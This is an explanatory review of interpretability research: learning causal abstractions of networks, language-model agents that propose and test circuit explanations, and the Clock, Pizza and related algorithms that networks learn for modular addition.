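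When both sets of rules were nonlinear, the correlation dropped to 0.63. Some drop is unavoidable because the theory allows any relabelling in this case. A measure unaffected by relabelling gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64. Other measures that should also be unaffected did not show the same recovery, and the researchers don't know why.

One result is encouraging for using the method on large networks. In a linear setting with 64 variables, training without interventions gave 0.83, about the same as training with them (0.81). But the setting was easy, and the results depended a lot on luck. For each graph, the researchers trained at least 60 versions of their model and kept the one that best fitted held-out data.

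### A network that tests divisibility by 6

Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether a whole number below one million is divisible by 6. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was almost perfectly accurate. A person would check that the last digit is even and that the digits sum to a multiple of 3.

The method learned three latents from 200,000 ordinary runs and 48,000 runs in which the researchers set one neuron to its value from another input. Nobody knew the true latents, so they compared the learned ones with concepts they expected the networks to use and with three that should be irrelevant. The table gives the best score for each concept, averaged over the five networks. The second measure also detects nonlinear relationships.

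| Concept | Role | Correlation | Dependence of any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | Expected | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | Expected | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | Expected | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | Expected | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 | Control | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 | Control | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 | Control | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The evidence that the latents encode evenness is strong. The correlation with divisibility by 6 adds little, because every multiple of 6 is even. A latent that encoded only evenness would correlate with divisibility by 6 at 0.45, so one that correlates with evenness at 0.80 should reach about 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36, and the observed value is 0.37. The other measure (0.55) suggests that the latents encode more than evenness. The sum of the digits did barely better than divisibility by 5, which was supposed to be irrelevant.

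This doesn't show that the method failed. The researchers point out that the networks may use a different strategy, such as a shortcut that works only up to a million. Or the networks may use a variant of the expected strategy. For example, a network could add up each digit's remainder after division by 3, so that 7 counts as 1 and 8 as 2. This sum is divisible by 3 exactly when the ordinary digit sum is, but across all numbers below a million, the correlation between the two sums is only 0.06. A latent holding the sum of remainders would therefore look like noise in the table.

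The latents come without names, so a person still has to guess the right concept to recognise one, but after the search instead of before it. That may be progress, since a latent that matches no concept on the list is a sign that the list is incomplete, though the latent could also just be a bad one.

The guess about evenness is good enough to test. With 9 as the base and 4 as the source, neither number is divisible by 6, but swapping the evenness from 4 into the network's run on 9 should make it answer that 9 is divisible by 6. Saulus and colleagues have not reported such swaps, and they list steering a network through its learned latents as future work.

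### What other methods need to know

Most other methods for learning abstractions need more information at the start. Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, learn the translation between two levels from a small sample that records variables at both levels. They then use the learned high-level model to speed up the search for the low-level one. Such a sample is hard for an interpretability researcher to get, because someone must propose the high-level variables before anyone can measure them.

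Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, want to answer causal questions from limited data, and their main method needs to know which low-level variables belong together. In one of their examples, a food scientist combines the carbohydrates, fat and protein in a dish into calories:

calories = 4 × carbohydrates + 9 × fat + 4 × protein

A dish with 50, 20 and 30 grams and one with 35, 20 and 45 grams both have 500 calories, so the high-level model treats them as the same. This is a mistake if protein affects body weight other than through its calories. Another version of the method learns the representation when the grouping is not available.

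A 2024 method by Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve uses data from interventions to learn a small model of whatever influences a chosen target variable. For a network, the obvious target is its answer. The method of Saulus and colleagues has no target and is meant to explain the activity of all the neurons, including activity that makes no difference to the answer.

Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024) come closest to the same aim in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, since they also use no information about the high-level model. They note that several high-level models are usually consistent with the same system, so they choose the one that best captures the variation in the low-level variables. This rules out trivial answers, but a network's algorithm may not depend on the quantity that varies most.

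| Method | What the researcher supplies | Main assumptions | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saulus and colleagues | Activations and the number of latents | Neurons connect through a few latents with anchors | Latents, their connections and their rules |
| Massidda and colleagues | Low-level data and a small sample from both levels | Linear rules and translation, non-Gaussian noise | The translation and models at both levels |
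| Xia and Bareinboim | Low-level data, groups of variables, some causal knowledge | The groups lose nothing that matters | A high-level model for answering causal questions |
| Kekić and colleagues | Data from interventions and a target | Interventions shift the low-level variables | A small model of what drives the target |
| Zhu and colleagues | Low-level data | Linear rules, and each variable belongs to one latent | The consistent model that captures most variation |

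The more recent methods in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) need data from both the low and high levels, but they don't need interventions or samples that match across the levels. The paper tests them on synthetic data and brain recordings.

The available interventions also limit how much detail any method can recover. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (2025) studies pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention that may change several latents at once. In general, such data determine only a coarser version of the causal model. For instance, if every intervention on an adding network changed the carry and the units digit together, the learned model might combine them into one variable.

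### From 96 neurons to a language model

The largest system Saulus and colleagues tried had 128 simulated variables, and their largest trained network had 96 neurons. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 384 times as many neurons in its MLP layers (36,864), and each takes a new value at every token. Intervening on each neuron in 500 runs, as they did for divisibility, would take about 18 million runs for a single token position. Checking that a layered graph has no loops takes little compute even at this size, but the researchers say that larger models will need better ways to optimise the rest.

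The assumptions may also be harder to satisfy in real networks. The anchor condition is less strict than requiring each neuron to belong to a single latent, and Saulus and colleagues defend it by comparing anchors to marker genes, each of which identifies one type of cell. But the small network for p AND q violates it, because both of its hidden neurons mix p with q. Superposition makes such mixing likely in language models. Looking for anchors among dictionary features instead of neurons might help, if the features are good enough.

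Ordinary networks also don't have sparse connections. In the divisibility networks, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so the true matrix contains only ones between neighbouring layers. That matrix factors into one latent per pair of layers, which reveals nothing about the algorithm. The method finds more interesting latents because it limits the number of connections, which leaves out weak ones. The proof of uniqueness doesn't strictly cover that approximation. It also assumes that the measured variables have no hidden common causes, but the neurons in the first layer all respond to the same digits.

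Attention adds a difficulty that these small networks don't have. With attention, the earlier tokens that influence the current one vary from input to input, while a factor graph uses the same connections for every input.

Finally, the researcher has to choose the number of latents. The theory assumes this choice is correct, and Saulus and colleagues have yet to study what happens when it is wrong. A search over two or three latents is reasonable for divisibility by 6 because people know roughly how many steps the task takes, but nobody would know what range to search for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

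## Using language-model agents to propose and test explanations

Most of the methods so far depend on a person at some point, whether to write the candidate, to group the features in a graph, or to recognise what a learned variable stands for. Several research groups have tried giving this work to an agent, here meaning a language model that can run code, read the results and decide what to do next. The agent usually works in a loop:

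1. Observe one part of the network, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, on a range of inputs.
2. Propose an explanation of what that part does.
3. Design an intervention that should have a particular effect if the explanation is right.
4. Run it.
5. Keep the explanation if the effect appears. Otherwise return to step 2 and take the failed explanation into account.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) demonstrate such a loop on a small transformer that reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are x. For "c x a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Their system, HYVE, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to study the MLP in the first layer. The agent found that the MLP's output for an x was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were only 0.04 to 0.07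 apart from each other. It proposed that the MLP marks each letter as x or not x. To test this, it replaced the MLP's output for an x with the one for a c, and then did the reverse. The effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 would be a complete switch, so the agent kept the explanation, which was correct.

### From neuron labels to agents

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave a language model the texts that most strongly activated a neuron and asked it to describe what the texts had in common. Others later did this for millions of sparse autoencoder features. People choose the experiment, and the language model only interprets the results, once. Its description can therefore fit the texts shown and still be wrong elsewhere, as happened with the feature for 6 and 9 in Claude's addition.

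In MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model chooses the experiments used to explain neurons in networks that process images. According to the MAIA prompt used in *AnyBottle* (2026), the agent can fetch the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's response. If the top images all show dogs on lawns, the agent can generate a dog on a beach and an empty lawn to test whether the neuron responds to the dog or the lawn. The agent is instructed to run small experiments and has to conclude after 25 rounds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, which can build on variables from its earlier experiments.

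Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a similar agent for features in language models. For each proposed label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then scores the label on seven measures. One feature's first label described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and the revised label described informal French in such texts. If two different labels do about equally well, the agent reports both.

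Their main result, that revised labels usually beat the first one, is weaker than it sounds. Each first label competed with labels from up to four rounds of revision. If all five labels were equally good and varied independently, a revised label would win 80% of the time by chance. Revised labels won 79% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% for GPT-4o mini. Revised labels often resemble each other, so the exact chance rate is hard to calculate. Comparing only the first and last labels, on new prompts, would be more informative.

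The agent can also search for features, such as those that are more active on Spanish prompts than on others. In a weight-sparse transformer, it found neurons that Gao and colleagues had identified by hand. But people must first sort the prompts into groups, so the search starts from categories they chose. And because the causal tests are optional, a label mainly describes when a feature is active. It may suggest a variable for a candidate model, but it doesn't describe what the network does with that variable.

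### Explaining the parts of a known circuit

HYVE gets closer to an algorithm because it tries to explain every component of a circuit and what the circuit does as a whole. Khan and colleagues give it the list of components, so it doesn't have to find the circuit. They also give it some example inputs with their outputs, but no description of the task.

To score the explanations, they needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. A tool called Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the language shaped like a transformer, into the weights of a real transformer. InterpBench is a collection of such networks, retrained so that their weights look more natural while each component keeps its job. Khan and colleagues took 84 of them, with 163 components in total, and gave each component one of five role tags:

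- An indicator detects a property of one token, such as being an x.
- A mapper transforms the value at each position separately.
- A combiner merges two or more signals.
- An aggregator summarises several positions, for instance as a count or a fraction.
- A router copies something from one position to another.

Two language models scored each role description from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct), with 0.5 for a partly correct one, and the lower of the two scores counted.

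| Language model running HYVE | Correct role tags | Quality of role descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

In this benchmark, every aggregator and router is an attention head, and every other component is an MLP. Labeling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would therefore get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64%, without running the network. Claude's 79% is clearly better than this baseline, but Qwen's 67% is barely better.

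An agent can often describe a task correctly without looking inside the network, by guessing the function from the examples. HYVE's instructions are to trust the examples if they conflict with the explanations of the components. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without HYVE's fixed steps. It described as many tasks correctly as HYVE did with the same language model (77%), but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases and never loaded the network in four. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent found the right algorithm.

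### Why the tests fail

Human raters checked a sample of 17 components and found that the three strongest language models almost always proposed explanations that followed from their observations (average score 1.94 out of 2). The models had more trouble testing the explanations. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests (1.71 out of 2), but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its test plans scored only 1.24. Newer models may make fewer coding errors, but a badly designed test is a problem even if its code runs.

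The other component of the x-counting network is an attention head that averages the MLP's marks over all positions so far, which gives the share of x's. One agent wrongly described the head as attending mainly to the x's. One test plan for the head was to remove its contribution and see whether the answers got worse, but they would get worse under either explanation, so the test can't distinguish them. Comparing the head's output on strings with different shares of x would have exposed the mistake, because a head that attended only to x's would average marks that all mean "x" and return the same value whatever the share.

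Testing helped overall. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude. The models still reached most of the correct answers without testing.

### Three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Networks compiled from programs are tidier than ordinary ones, so Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit that Mamidanna and others had found in Llama-3-8B for sums such as A + B + C. They selected ten components and worked out each one's role by hand. Three human raters then judged the agents' descriptions:

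| Language model running HYVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark but did worst here. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output pointed towards the answer. Two late attention heads have outputs like this, yet the network still gets every sum right when either is removed.

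The loop worked well on another head, which carries the third number, C, to the end of the prompt. Claude first proposed that this was the main head for C. Removing it made no difference to accuracy, so the agent rejected that explanation. It then proposed that the head is a backup, which matters only when two other heads that carry C are missing. The researchers' own experiments agree:

| Heads for C that were removed | Accuracy |
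|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| The main head | 75% |
| The main head and the first backup | 41% |
| The main head and both backups | 12% |

A researcher who removed one component at a time would have concluded that the last head does nothing.

Even if all ten roles were correct, they would not specify an algorithm for adding three numbers. Five of the heads bring A, B and C to the last token, where an MLP in layer 20 helps compute the sum. The hand-written role for this MLP is to build some hidden arithmetic feature, because its output didn't look like the answer or like A + B, A + C or B + C. So the roles leave open whether the network adds two of the numbers first and, if so, which two. The candidates for the sum of three digits differed on this point.

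### Why agreement with published explanations is weak evidence

Many evaluations check whether research agents can reproduce published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent this way on six circuits that researchers had already explained. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and could see which tokens an attention head attends to, estimate which words a component's output favours, and swap in activations from another prompt. It kept three to five hypotheses at a time and made about 14 tool calls per component. For comparison, the study gave the same model a fixed set of results from ten prompts and asked for an explanation in a single pass.

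GPT-5 judged which of the published descriptions each explanation matched. Both systems did fairly well, though usually not perfectly, and the agent did no better overall than the single pass. Matching is fairly easy, since each paper has only two to seven descriptions and an explanation only has to be closer to the right one than to the others.

The bigger problem is that the language model may have already memorised the answer. One of the circuits, among the best-known results in the field, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without running any experiments, it listed the roles and the attention heads that perform them, including the exact three heads that copy the right name. During the analysis, however, the agent did not report recognising the task. It mostly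 used different terms from the original paper, and its explanations contained mistakes. An explanation can therefore come from memory even when its wording seems original and it contains errors.

An agent can also guess how an unfamiliar circuit works. Claude wrote that it was unfamiliar with another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, and then described how one might work. The circuit would link each object to its box, find the box named in the question, look back to where the text mentioned it, and copy the object. Haklay and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with the published account. However, the guess omits the part that researchers had to discover, which is that the circuit passes the object's position in the list from one group of heads to the next.

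The published explanation is also sometimes wrong, so an agent that contradicts it may be correct. One head in Pythia-160M had been described as attending to the previous token, but it attended most to that token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. One of the 40 heads that supposedly fetch the right object from the list of boxes attended most to that object in just 2% of cases.

### Scrambling the evidence

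To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results for the Mary and John circuit before the agent saw them:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the real results, and at α = 1 it sees only noise. The accuracy of both the agent and the single pass dropped clearly only when α was above 0.7. This drop suggests that the explanations did not come from memory alone. It is less clear why accuracy barely fell when more than half of each result was noise.

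Memory is one possible reason, but the shuffled results still contain a lot of information. Suppose a head puts 0.82 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.02 on each of nine other tokens. With α = 0.7, "Mary" gets 0.26 and some random token gets 0.58. On one prompt, the random token looks more important. Over ten prompts, though, the agent could have noticed that the random token usually changes while the correct name gets 0.26 every time.

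Renumbering the heads within each layer might be a cleaner test. It wouldn't change what the network computes, but an agent that remembered the role of "head 9.9" would assign that role to the wrong head.

### A score that needs no published answer

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to evaluate part of an explanation without comparing it to human work. They use their agent's descriptions to group a circuit's heads by function. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends, separately swap those that determine what it copies, and average the two effects to get a distance between the heads.

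For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score is

(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.75. If the values are swapped, the score is −0.75, which suggests that the head is in the wrong group. The table shows the average score over the heads in each circuit except the one for comparing years, which was not scored this way.

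| Circuit | Random groups | Groups in the original paper | Agent's groups | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups are better than random ones but mostly worse than the researchers', and the agent again has no consistent advantage over the single pass. However, this measures only the grouping, so a group with the right heads would get the same score even if its description were completely wrong. Two heads that don't affect the task would also appear interchangeable.

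### From roles to a whole causal model

The systems in this section explain units of different sizes, and their tests differ too:

| System | What it explains | What it returns | How it tests the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | One neuron in a vision network | A description | The neuron's response to new images |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | One feature | A label, or several | The feature's response to new prompts, with optional interventions |
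| Khan and colleagues | Each component of a known circuit | Roles and a task description | Interventions on the component |
| Haklay and colleagues | Each component of a known circuit | Roles and groups | Swaps with activations from other prompts |
| Hayes and colleagues | One attention head | A Python program | Overlap with real attention, then replacement of the head |

None of them returns a causal model of a whole computation. The programs for attention heads come closest, but each covers only where one head attends. Turning an agent's explanations into a candidate model would take more precision than a role tag requires. For the x-counting network, the MLP's role gives a variable m for each position, which is 1 if the letter is x and 0 otherwise. The attention head is an aggregator, but that tag applies equally to a head that computes the share of x's and one that counts them for a later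 step to divide by the length. The two candidates are:

share stored: s = average of m so far, then output = s

count stored: k = sum of m so far, then output = k ÷ position

Both candidates give the right output for every string. To separate them, we can take the head's output at the second position of "x c", where the share is 1/2 and the count is 1, and insert it at the fourth position of another string. The first candidate then predicts an output of 1/2, and the second predicts 1/4. An agent could easily write both models and run this swap, but someone has to ask it for competing models and for inputs on which they disagree.

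*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026), which is about inferring causes from data, proposes that agents should inspect data and explain methods but never supply causal links, because their suggestions may reflect associations in text rather than evidence. This seems too strict for interpretability, where researchers can test a candidate, whatever its source, by intervening on the network as often as they like. But it would be sensible to let the agent propose candidates and use fixed, human-checked code to run the swaps, calculate the IIA and include the trivial rivals in the comparison, so that the results depend less on the agent's skill at testing.

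Agents clearly make it practical to test many explanations. Running HYVE cost about $0.40 per circuit with Gemini and $1.76 with Claude, and Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls in total. At these prices, a researcher no longer has a good reason to stop after one plausible algorithm. An agent could write down H1, H2, H3 and dozens of variants of the toy formula, and find inputs on which their predictions differ.

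The candidates come largely from what people have written. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) takes advantage of this to model how people form hypotheses. It has a language model suggest the hypotheses, because training on human text gives the model some human assumptions. A trained network doesn't have to share those assumptions. For the shuffling task, an agent would probably have proposed the associative algorithm, but perhaps not the parity-associative one. Current benchmarks can't show whether agents would find such an algorithm, because people wrote every program in InterpBench and every explanation that Haklay and colleagues used for comparison.

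## Algorithms that researchers did not expect

Interpretability researchers have sometimes reverse-engineered a network and found an algorithm that nobody had considered as a candidate. The best-known example comes from modular addition, which means adding numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p (12 on a clock).

### Adding by rotation

Anyone listing candidates for this task would probably start with adding the numbers and subtracting p if the sum reaches p, or with storing a table of answers. Researchers were interested in the task mainly because of a puzzle about training. In 2022, Power and others at OpenAI reported that small networks could memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learn to solve those too. They called this grokking.

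In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113 and studied what it had learned. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

One of the researchers, Tom Lieberum, found that activations inside the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, showed that the network's representation of the inputs had substantial weight on only 6 of 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these. Neither of the obvious candidate algorithms predicts such waves, so the researchers proposed an algorithm that uses them.

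For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. Each number a becomes the angle wa, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Combine the two inputs with products of sines and cosines:

   cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

   sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

2. Give every possible answer c a score:

   cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

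3. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The algorithm never checks whether the sum has passed p, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

Take a = 5, b = 4 and p = 7, with k = 1. Then w is 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The first product formula gives

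cos w(5+4) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

and the second gives a sine of 0.97. The table shows the scores for this frequency and the other two:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
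| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The peak is at c = 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The right answer leads the next-best answer by only 0.38 with one frequency and by 3.50 with all three. When p is 113, a single frequency gives a lead of about 0.0015, which is why the network needs several.

Nanda and colleagues tested the proposal in four ways:

- The periodic pattern appeared in the embeddings, the attention weights, the neurons and the output scores.
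- A sum of cos w(a+b−c) over the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores.
- A formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons.
- Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse. Removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%.

In another test, the researchers deleted the ten directions in the activations that hold the sines and cosines of a + b. The loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the network computes with these waves. They are not interchange interventions, because they delete or replace parts instead of swapping values between inputs.

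In a later review of his blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that people often overrate the specific algorithm. He cared more about having shown that one can recover "non-trivial and unexpected algorithms" from a trained network, and he noted that some details of even this small model remained unclear.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The product formulas multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which a transformer can do with attention. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation algorithm the Clock. They also trained a network with constant attention weights, so its attention couldn't do this multiplication, and the network still learned modular addition with p = 59.

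Two observations were evidence that this network did not use the Clock. A small change to the representation of a affected the scores in almost exactly the same way as the same change to b, which the Clock does not predict. The score for the right answer also depended on the difference a − b, which does not appear in the Clock's formula.

Zhong and colleagues therefore proposed a new candidate, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle:

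midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The direction of the midpoint depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. A further step, which needs only absolute values, converts the midpoint into scores:

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)

Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

The Clock and the Pizza differ in the score they give the correct answer. Modulo 7, the sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both leave 2. With k = 1, the Clock gives this answer a score of 1 for both sums, but the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs (1,7), (2,8) and (3,9) all have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza cannot distinguish the answers 8, 10 and 12. Using several circles with different frequencies can compensate for this. The network with constant attention was 32.8% accurate when the researchers kept only one circle and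 91.4% accurate when they kept three.

When only one circle was left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a good but imperfect fit. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found sharp switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves.

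### Attempts to unify the accounts

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, started with a textbook candidate, the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits addition modulo p into smaller problems if p is a product of numbers with no common factor. To add 12 and 9 modulo 15, for instance, one can add them modulo 3 and modulo 5. The results are 0 and 1, and 6 is the only number from 0 to 14 with those remainders.

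At first the evidence supported this candidate, since networks preferred frequencies that divide p. But many networks learned only one such frequency, along with several that did not divide p, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency. They therefore loosened the theorem so that each frequency favours a set of answers that are neighbours on its circle, which they call an approximate coset. The network combines these sets to identify the right answer.

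In the table for 5 + 4, the scores are positive for 1, 2 and 3 when k = 1, for 2, 5 and 6 when k = 2, and for 0, 2 and 4 when k = 3. Only 2 has a positive score for all three values of k.

McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows slowly with p. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough to give the right answer a lead of a tenth of the maximum score with 90% probability when p = 113, and eleven are enough when p = 113,000. In support of their account, they found that first-layer neurons closely followed simple waves in networks of one to four layers. Later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

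This account covers both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms, partly because it is less detailed than either. It describes a template but does not specify how a network computes each set.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made the stronger claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They grouped the neurons by frequency in the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the model with ordinary attention ran the Clock, the inputs to each group should lie on a circle. Instead, they filled a disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza do.

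The researchers also trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Neurons in the networks with constant attention and in those with ordinary attention responded most strongly when a was close to b, and the two distributions were 0.02 apart on a standard measure of distance. The distribution for fully connected networks that add the two representations was about 0.10 from one and 0.12 from the other. When fully connected networks received a and b side by side, however, their first layer formed a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so the researchers regard all four designs as using variants of one algorithm.

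An interchange intervention could test the disputed point directly by inserting the attention output for 6 + 3 into the run on 5 + 4. Both sums equal 2 modulo 7, so the Clock predicts no change, but the Pizza predicts that the score for 2 at k = 1 will fall from 0.90 to 0.22.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how individual neurons combine in a fully connected network. Each neuron follows one wave with a shift φ, and its output weights follow the same wave with the shift 2φ. Their theory uses neurons that square their input, so a neuron computes

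(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))²

Each neuron alone gives a noisy answer. But the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so the parts that depend on φ cancel when the network adds up many neurons. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. Working through the algebra, the contribution that remains is

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos w(a+b−c)

This is the Pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value, which fits the claim that fully connected networks of this kind use a Pizza algorithm. The formula also has small false peaks at the remainders of 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 with all three frequencies, the correct answer, 2, scores 1.25, the false peaks at 1 and 3 score 0.38, and the other candidates score −0.50. He and colleagues call this a "flawed indicator function", but the network still picks the right answer.

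They also explain which frequency a neuron ends up with. Several frequencies compete during training, and the one that happens to start out strongest and with its input and output shifts best aligned wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that this analysis assumes waves are the right way to describe the weights, and tries instead to derive the waves from the training data. If that succeeds, theory could in principle supply such a candidate algorithm before anyone examines the network's internals.

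In another recent case, the networks' behaviour would not have helped researchers find the algorithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on data with so many wrong answers that they never generalised. Their weights resembled square waves, which jump between two values, and the shifts of these waves still mostly followed the right rule. An idealised network built with those shifts scored 95.8%, while the trained networks scored 0.40%. The researchers supplied the shape of the algorithm in the idealised network, so the result shows only that the trained networks contained the right shifts.

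### Multiplication and shuffles

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks trained on modular multiplication use only a few frequencies when analyzed with a Fourier transform designed for multiplication, and that their neurons fall into clear groups. Earlier studies found that these networks used nearly every frequency, which suggested that multiplication needed a different and messier algorithm than addition. The paper attributes that result to the usual Fourier transform, which is designed for addition.

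The network multiplies by adding logarithms. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 5 by 3 modulo 7 is equivalent to adding their base-3 logarithms, 5 and 1, which gives 6. The logarithms repeat after six steps, so 6 is the same as 0, which is the logarithm of 1. The answer 1 is correct because 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The network can therefore use the rotation algorithm with the numbers in a different order around the circle. Researchers already had almost the right candidate but were looking for its variables in the wrong coordinates.

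Diffusion models, which generate images, can also use the familiar rotations when they learn modular addition from pictures. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), they encode the images as periodic features and combine those features using the same trigonometric formulas.

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set with an operation that can always be undone. Shuffles of five objects form another group, with 120 members. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether the rotation algorithm extends to all groups and proposed one that does. Each member a of the group becomes a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices does the same job as combining members:

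ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The score for an answer c is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix product ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. It is highest when c = ab, because the three matrices cancel out. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos w(a+b−c). This is called the representation account because mathematicians call ρ a representation.

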